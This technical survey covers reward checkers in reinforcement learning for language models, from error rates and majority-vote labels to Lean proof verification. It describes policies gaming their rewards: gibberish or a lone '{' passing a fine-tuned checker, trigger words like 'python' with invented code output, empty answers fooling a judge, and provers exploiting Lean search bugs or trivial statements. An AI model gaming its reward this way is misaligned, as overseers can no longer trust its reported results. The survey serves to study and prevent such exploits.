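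Adding tests written by a language model can stop a checker from accepting wrong patches but make it reject correct ones. In the same audit, 61.9% of the model-written tests were defective and rejected the correct patch. Running each new test on the correct patch first exposes these defects. A repair procedure that included such a check fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

Model-written checkers can work well when what they check is simple. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a policy learns to find counterexamples in algebra and number theory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a separate checker for each theorem. One of the researchers independently judged 177 of the policy's outputs. None pointed to a faulty checker, and there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit one. With a sample of that size, the true fault rate could still be as high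 as about 1.7%.

### What false rejections cost

If the checker rejects the only right answer in a group, every response gets a reward of zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Xu and colleagues saw this often early in training, when the rule-based checker found no right answer for half of the questions, while the language models found none for only 35%. This mainly affects hard questions, where few responses are right.

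The usual remedy is to send a model only the answers that the rules reject. This keeps the rules' near-perfect precision on the answers they accept and saves most of the computation. Huang and colleagues used such a combination to raise a 7-billion-parameter policy's average on six benchmarks from 55.1% to 58.3%. When GPT-4o graded the tests in place of the rules, the gain shrank from 3.2 points to 2.0. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter checker added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. They also note that its false acceptance rate is unreported.

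A more accurate checker doesn't always provide a better reward. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small checking model, it recognised 62% of the right answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%. But a policy later learned to exploit the fine-tuned checker by submitting a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, a problem the less accurate original didn't have.

### Error rates and the learning signal

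Two rates describe how often a checker errs:

ρ+ = the probability that it accepts a wrong answer

ρ− = the probability that it rejects a right answer

A right answer then earns 1 − ρ− on average and a wrong one earns ρ+. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes anything that both kinds of answer receive, so the signal that remains is proportional to J. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of right answers then exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ.

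Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, studied both kinds of error. They give the example of a rule that rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. Gupta and Joshi cite the rates they measured on MATH-500. The last column shows J/σ for a policy that gets half its answers right.

| Checker | ρ+ (%) | ρ− (%) | J | Difference in advantage |
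|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Rule | 0 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Language model | 33.6 | 16.2 | 0.50 | 1.02 |

The model accepts 83.8% of right answers and 33.6% of wrong ones. These errors cut the reward signal roughly in half, but right answers are still more likely to earn the reward. This holds even on hard questions where most accepted answers are wrong. If the policy is right only 10% of the time, 78% of the answers the model accepts are wrong.

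Rad and colleagues follow the share p of wrong responses over the course of training. With a learning rate of η, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

If J is positive, p shrinks toward zero. If J is zero, p only drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. The formula also implies that learning is slow when nearly all responses are wrong and never starts if all of them are. False rejections slow the end of training in particular, because they make the rewards vary even when almost every answer is right, which keeps σ above zero. As a result, p falls only in proportion to 1/t, whereas without false rejections it eventually falls in proportion to 1/t².

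Rad and colleagues conclude that errors affect how fast a model learns but not the eventual outcome, as long as J is positive. Their experiments with a small Qwen model on programming tasks confirmed that the direction of learning changes at J = 0. But in a run of limited length, the errors also lowered the final result. Gupta and Joshi report an accuracy of 20.8% with a clean reward. At J = 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, so two checkers with the same J may not be equally good.

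*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on GSM8K with two small Qwen models. Sampling many more responses per question did not close the accuracy gap the errors had caused. The theory assumes unlimited training, which no real run has, so these results don't refute it. It also assumes no penalty for drifting from the original model, though some training recipes include one.

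If a developer knows both rates, the reward can be corrected. Replacing the observed reward r with

(r − ρ+) / J

makes the average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. For the language model in the table, acceptance becomes worth 1.32 and rejection −0.67. Applied to the raw rewards, this would have no effect under GRPO, because normalising the rewards within the group cancels it. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after that step. They also developed a version that needs only ρ−, which a small model can estimate by rechecking some of the rejected answers.

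With real checkers, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026) takes a similar approach, estimating how often the reward flips and then removing the bias. All these corrections assume that a checker treats every wrong answer alike.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Most checkers accept some wrong answers every time and others never, and a policy can learn which ones they accept. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the question or response. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program could always compute the true answer, so they could add errors to the reward and still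 measure real accuracy.

| Error added to the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors at rates of 20% or 50% | Slower learning, mostly with a similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

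Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The two errors look almost the same, but a policy that opened with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while one that learned to mention Python wrote code and made up the output because it could not run the code.

Once a trigger always earns the reward, honest attempts score below the group's average if they sometimes fail, so training makes them less common. This is the β > α case of Wen and colleagues' theorem.

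Egashira and colleagues predict which triggers are dangerous from a quantity they call conditional advantage. It is the average advantage, computed with the true rewards, of the responses that contain the trigger:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain t

If C(t) is negative, training usually collapses when the trigger is common from the start, but a rare trigger tends to disappear before it does any harm. If C(t) is positive, the trigger spreads along with good behaviour and accuracy levels off.

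The checker that accepted near misses shows how accuracy can level off. Within about 50 steps, almost every response passed, and the policy can't learn from equal rewards. One version allowed an error as large as the right answer. For 16/64, it would accept 1/3 as well as 1/4, so all four rationales would score 1. A stricter version accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, but the policy ended up worse, apparently because it learned to overestimate or underestimate.

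A checker's error rate can therefore be low before training and rise during it. If one wrong response in a hundred contains the trigger, ρ+ is 1% and J is 0.99. Once every response contains it, the checker accepts everything, and J is 0.

False rejections were much less harmful, because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and went on learning. Using a correct checker every tenth step was enough to restore progress where accuracy had levelled off, but preventing the collapse required one every second step. In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

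### Errors in checkers that people use

Egashira and colleagues deliberately planted the errors they studied. Errors that arise naturally can be just as damaging, as in the training runs where policies got empty responses past a judge or listed train labels instead of finding a rule. But a policy does not exploit every false positive.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, preregistered the main analyses and trained two sets of models on the same 250 programming tasks. One set earned its reward from the original tests, about three per task. The other used a newer suite with about 105 per task. The weaker original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but after 400 steps the two sets of models differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75.

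Roughly half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real mistakes. The others failed the newer tests without being clearly wrong. The number of false positives didn't grow during training, even when Zhang extended it to 800 steps, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different. They shared no trick that worked across tasks, so training probably had little to reinforce. Zhang tested only small models, and a stronger policy or a much longer run might still find such a trick.

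Developers can find such weaknesses beforehand. For each task, Zhang drew 16 solutions from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. This count correlated at 0.80 with the amount of undeserved reward the model later received on that task.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. They also argue that the type of checker doesn't determine whether it errs by accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. Rules that compare answers mostly err by rejecting right ones, but a rule that tests only part of the task accepts too many wrong ones. Language models mostly err by accepting wrong answers, although one reward model rejected 39.2% of right answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

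Nearly all of these rates were measured on fixed collections of responses. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring ρ+ and ρ− on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and tracking a more reliable reward alongside the one used for training. They found no single remedy that had worked against all three types of error (random, systematic and exploitable).

### The majority answer as the label

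Without an answer key, a policy can generate its own labels. It answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every response that matches it gets a reward of 1. Yang and colleagues classify these rewards as needing no human judgment of individual responses, but warn that they are more vulnerable to shared errors because they are based on less independent evidence.

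The best-known version is *TTRL* (2025), by Zuo and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi report that only 37% of its labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of its rewards were, because a wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0 if it doesn't match the wrong label. Suppose a model answers a hard question 50 times. Three responses share one wrong answer, one response is right, and the other 46 give 46 different wrong answers. The shared wrong answer becomes the label, but the 46 other wrong responses still correctly get 0, so 92% of the rewards are correct.

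The remaining 8% matter most, though, because the three matching wrong answers get the only positive advantages, and the right answer gets the same penalty as the other 46. On this question, ρ− is 100% and ρ+ is 3/49, which makes J about −0.06. When the most common answer is right, J is 1. The method therefore reinforces the model's most common answer, which helps when that answer is right and does harm when it is wrong.

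Rewarding responses that match the majority answer can work well for a short time or on a small set of questions. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. But in one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, longer training on large datasets failed with every self-generated reward by about 1,000 steps, even in the most stable settings. As a policy settles on fewer answers, its wrong answers match wrong labels more often. If 45 of 50 responses shared a wrong answer and the other five were also wrong, only 10% of the rewards would be correct, because only those five would be marked wrong. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the training reward kept rising.

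Training can do damage that average accuracy doesn't show. Across three models, it erased the right answer on 21.6% of problems and produced new right answers on 0.7%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose. A little outside information can prevent collapse. Labeling 20% of the problems did so when they were chosen carefully, but not when they were chosen at random. Another method checks the majority answer with a formal proof.

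### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, even though a reward that ignores the response has a J of 0 and should teach the model nothing. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

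Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations. One is that GRPO's limit on the size of each update favours what the model already tends to write. For this Qwen model, that includes code-like reasoning, which suits these problems.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group of researchers argues that the bias from the update limit is too small to explain the effect, and that strong models from other families also improve.

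The question is still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. But if a random reward can produce most of the improvement that a correct one does, improvement alone is poor evidence that a reward is good. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Wen et al., Mang et al. and Zhou et al. also relied on Qwen models for their main results.

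Comparing two rewards on the same model is safer than comparing a trained model with an untrained one, since any gain unrelated to the reward should appear in both runs. A run with random rewards would measure that gain directly, but few of the studies include one. The collapse Egashira and colleagues observed is harder to dismiss, because they tested both OLMo and Qwen and generated new sums that neither model could have memorised.

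## Checking the reasoning with formal proof

An answer check cannot reject rationale B, because cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right fraction. A proof checker can reject it if someone first writes the argument in a formal language that gives every step an exact meaning. The checker tests the argument itself, so a reward based on its result depends on the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

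### What a proof checker does

A formal proof is detailed enough for a computer to check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, a user writes a statement, such as 16/64 = 1/4, and then instructions for deriving it. Lean expands the instructions into a full derivation, which a small program called the kernel accepts only if every inference is valid. Users can also cite results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

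A prover is a model that writes formal proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes its reward as typically binary, based on whether it completes a proof. A single invalid step makes the reward zero. In the earlier twenty-step example, the judge accepted 36% of sound rationales and 7.5% of those with one flaw. The kernel accepts 100% of sound complete formal proofs and 0% of flawed ones, apart from software bugs and limits on time or memory. Persuasive wording has no effect on the kernel, but it can mislead a trained verifier that grades proofs in ordinary English, like the one in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

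The kernel rejects a proof with any gap, even a small one that a mathematician would fill without noticing. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres, took about 20 work-years to write. A prover also learns nothing from a binary reward on theorems where all its attempts fail. But Lean reports where a proof fails, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) applies Lean's checks to the process of proving as well as the result.

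Many provers write informal reasoning before the formal proof. The kernel checks only the formal proof, so the informal reasoning gets an ordinary outcome reward.

### How provers learn

Early work on Lean used expert iteration, which resembles STaR but uses Lean's kernel to filter the proofs. No one has to supply example proofs, but the method needs many formal statements.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof obtained its formal problems by machine translation. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says that a fine-tuned Gemini model translated about a million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into Lean. The full training set had 80 million problems. To solve a particularly hard problem, AlphaProof generated variants of it and ran further reinforcement learning on only the problem and its variants. It reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

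Translation errors do limited harm in this kind of training. If the translator accidentally changes a problem, the prover can still learn from a valid proof of the altered statement. The error matters when someone wants a solution to the original problem.

Open provers such as Kimina-Prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 also learned by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to break a theorem into smaller goals. A more recent open system, Numina-Lean-Agent, instead gives the general coding agent Claude Code a set of Lean tools. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. Seed-Prover 1.5, which learned to call such tools during training, solved 11. Numina-Lean-Agent's result is weak evidence about kernel rewards, because the agent relies on a general model that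 Anthropic trained and does not release.

### Machine-checked proof in late 2026

In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof follows an argument published in 1995. The proof also completed a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalize, according to *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena. Four days later, OpenAI announced a new theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and released a Lean proof with it.

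On November 20, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean code runs to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on four grounds:

1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
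2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes, so software can quickly check a proof that is far too long for anyone to read.

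The communities used several checkers because any one of them might have a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner wrote con-leche, one of the checkers for the Riemann proof, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. But a prover can also be rewarded for triggering a bug by accident, and training would then reinforce the behavior that triggered it. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug outside the kernel. The bug let a search command report success without a proof that the kernel had checked. Lean's developers have since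 fixed it.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement means what its author intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), another Xena post, gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no proof of it would pass.

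Such a mistake is easy to spot in two lines, but other statements depend on much more code. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author knew of nobody who had carefully checked all of them. A statement can also be correct but not be the one a reader expects. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, it supplied Lean code for 290 theorems. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

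Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in five widely used sets of Lean problems. Their programs produced 4,833 findings across 13 released versions, which together contain about 10,000 problems. The same problem can appear in several versions, and most findings are warnings, such as a division without a guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. The programs certified 398 of the findings. Half of these, 199, are statements in a single dataset that were entered as axioms, which lets a prover "prove" them by citing them.

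Some translation errors make a statement easier than the original problem, or even trivial. In one case, a translator wrote contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. Other errors make the statement impossible to prove. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and a formula that looks correct may be false. The researchers corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two.

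In training, a statement that is too easy does more harm than an unprovable one. The prover earns reward for solving something other than the intended problem, whereas an unprovable statement only wastes attempts.

Language models can help find these mismatches, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

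### Translating a rationale

Ordinary rationales are not formal proofs, so a model has to translate them before a checker can assess them. Rationale B shows how much depends on this translation. "Cancel the sixes" implies a general rule about shared digits:

for all digits a, b and c from 1 to 9, (10a + b) / (10b + c) = a/c

With a = 1, b = 6 and c = 4, this gives 16/64 = 1/4. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4, it gives 12/24 = 1/4, which is false. Lean can therefore prove the rule wrong, and a faithful translation of B fails.

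A looser translation keeps only the claim that 16/64 = 1/4. Lean proves this by arithmetic, without using B's reason, and the rationale passes. A translator could also make B's rule true by restricting it to digits for which 9ac = b(10a − c), the condition under which cancelling works, but that condition doesn't appear in B.

These are the rewards for the four responses:

| | Rationale | Answer check | Loose translation | Faithful translation |
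|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Divides both numbers by 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Cancels the sixes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Divides by 16, but gets 64 ÷ 16 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | States the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The loose translation gives the same rewards as an answer check. The faithful translation gives A and D a GRPO advantage of +1 and B and C an advantage of −1. D still passes because its only claim is true and the checker fills in the missing arithmetic. To reject D, the reward would also have to require the rationale to include those steps.

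### A Lean check on the majority answer

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check answers without a reference answer. Majority-vote rewards can reinforce a popular wrong answer, so it rewards the most common answer only if Lean verifies it. The policy answers each question eight times. A separate system translates the question and the most common answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, every response with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

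A failed attempt doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because the translation or the proof search may have failed. The method then gives the majority answer a slight penalty and compares the other answers with one another. Let α be the majority's share of all responses. For a response outside the majority, let z be the share of the other minority responses that agree with it, and z̄ the average of z over the minority. The rewards are

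majority: −cα + cα²

others: α(z − z̄) + cα²

with c = 0.01. Suppose four responses give one answer, two give another, and the remaining two differ from everyone else's. If the proof attempt fails, GRPO's advantages are −0.04 for the majority, +1.46 for the pair and −1.37 for the two single answers. The runner-up therefore gets strong reinforcement without any proof, even if the majority was right.

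Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general tasks.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Lean check with the fallback above | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Lean check, all responses get 0 if the proof fails | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
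| Lean check, majority rewarded if the proof fails | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Language-model judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |

The full method matched training on reference answers for all three models. With the Lean check but no fallback, scores fell by 0.7 to 1.9 points, and the Llama model did slightly worse than with a plain majority vote. The fallback may help by keeping the policy's answers varied. The number of different answers per question stayed high during training but quickly collapsed under majority voting.

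On the training questions, 84.5% of the answers that the Lean system accepted were right, compared with 75.9% of those the judge accepted. Chen and colleagues attribute the system's errors to the stages before the kernel, such as translation, so in the other 15.5% of cases Lean had presumably proved a statement that did not match the question.

The check covers only the answer, so it corresponds to the loose translation of B. For "Simplify 16/64", the majority answer is 1/4, Lean verifies it, and A, B and D each get 1.

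### Translating every step

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, translate each step of a rationale instead. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula.
2. A program called Z3, which solves logical constraints, tests whether the formula contradicts the earlier steps and premises or follows from them.
3. If it does neither, the language model looks for additional premises in the question, the supplied documents or common sense.
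4. Z3 tests whether these premises are consistent with what came before and whether the step now follows.

The rationale passes if every step follows. Otherwise, the method marks the faulty step as contradictory, unsupported or impossible to translate.

In one example, a child named Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent. The rationale claims that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023, and therefore qualifies for a benefit open to children under 21. The first claim needs a common-sense premise, which the model translates as

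age in a given year ≤ that year − year of birth

Given the premise that Charlie is at most 18, the solver would find the claim "Charlie is at most 15" unsupported. Feng and colleagues say the method would report a contradiction, but an age of at most 18 doesn't rule out an age of at most 15. Detecting the contradiction requires a lower limit on Charlie's age, which is obvious to a person but missing from the translation.

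They tested the method on rationales written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The table, calculated from their results, shows how often rationales passed when their answers were right and when they were wrong.

| Questions | Right answers (%) | Pass rate with a right answer (%) | Pass rate with a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 75.8 | 56 | 11 |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 81.4 | 26 | 21 |
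| Tax law (SARA) | 80.0 | 17 | 10 |

Passing the check is a useful sign that an answer is right on logic puzzles, but a weak one in biomedicine and tax law. As a reward for right answers, the check would have a J of 0.45 on the puzzles, compared with only 0.05 in biomedicine and 0.07 in tax law. The check may still detect bad reasoning behind right answers, but these results measure only whether the answer was correct.

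Feng and colleagues also used the verdicts in training. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Claude's rationales. They then trained it on pairs in which one rationale passed the check and the other failed, to make the model more likely to generate the passing one.

| Training | Puzzles: accuracy (%) | Puzzles: pass rate (%) | Biomedicine: accuracy (%) | Biomedicine: pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
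| None | 47.5 | 21.8 | 77.4 | 22.8 |
| Randomly chosen rationales | 47.3 | 24.6 | 78.5 | 22.9 |
| Rationales that passed | 51.1 | 23.2 | 79.7 | 22.9 |
| Rationales that passed, then pairs | 51.8 | 27.8 | 79.4 | 26.8 |

Selecting rationales that passed the proof check improved accuracy, partly because more of them had correct answers. Training on pairs of rationales raised the pass rate by about 4 points but barely changed accuracy. Because the same check supplied the training signal and measured the pass rate, the model may have learned to reason better, or only to write steps that are easier to translate into formal statements.

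Even a perfect translation would leave the premises unverified. If a model claims that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air is hotter there, the translator can add the premise "water boils at a lower temperature in hotter air". The conclusion then follows logically from two false claims. Feng and colleagues screen premises with a language-model judge, which rated 83.9% of the common-sense premises in the tax-law rationales acceptable. The judge can make the same factual errors as the policy, and neither Z3 nor Lean can correct them.
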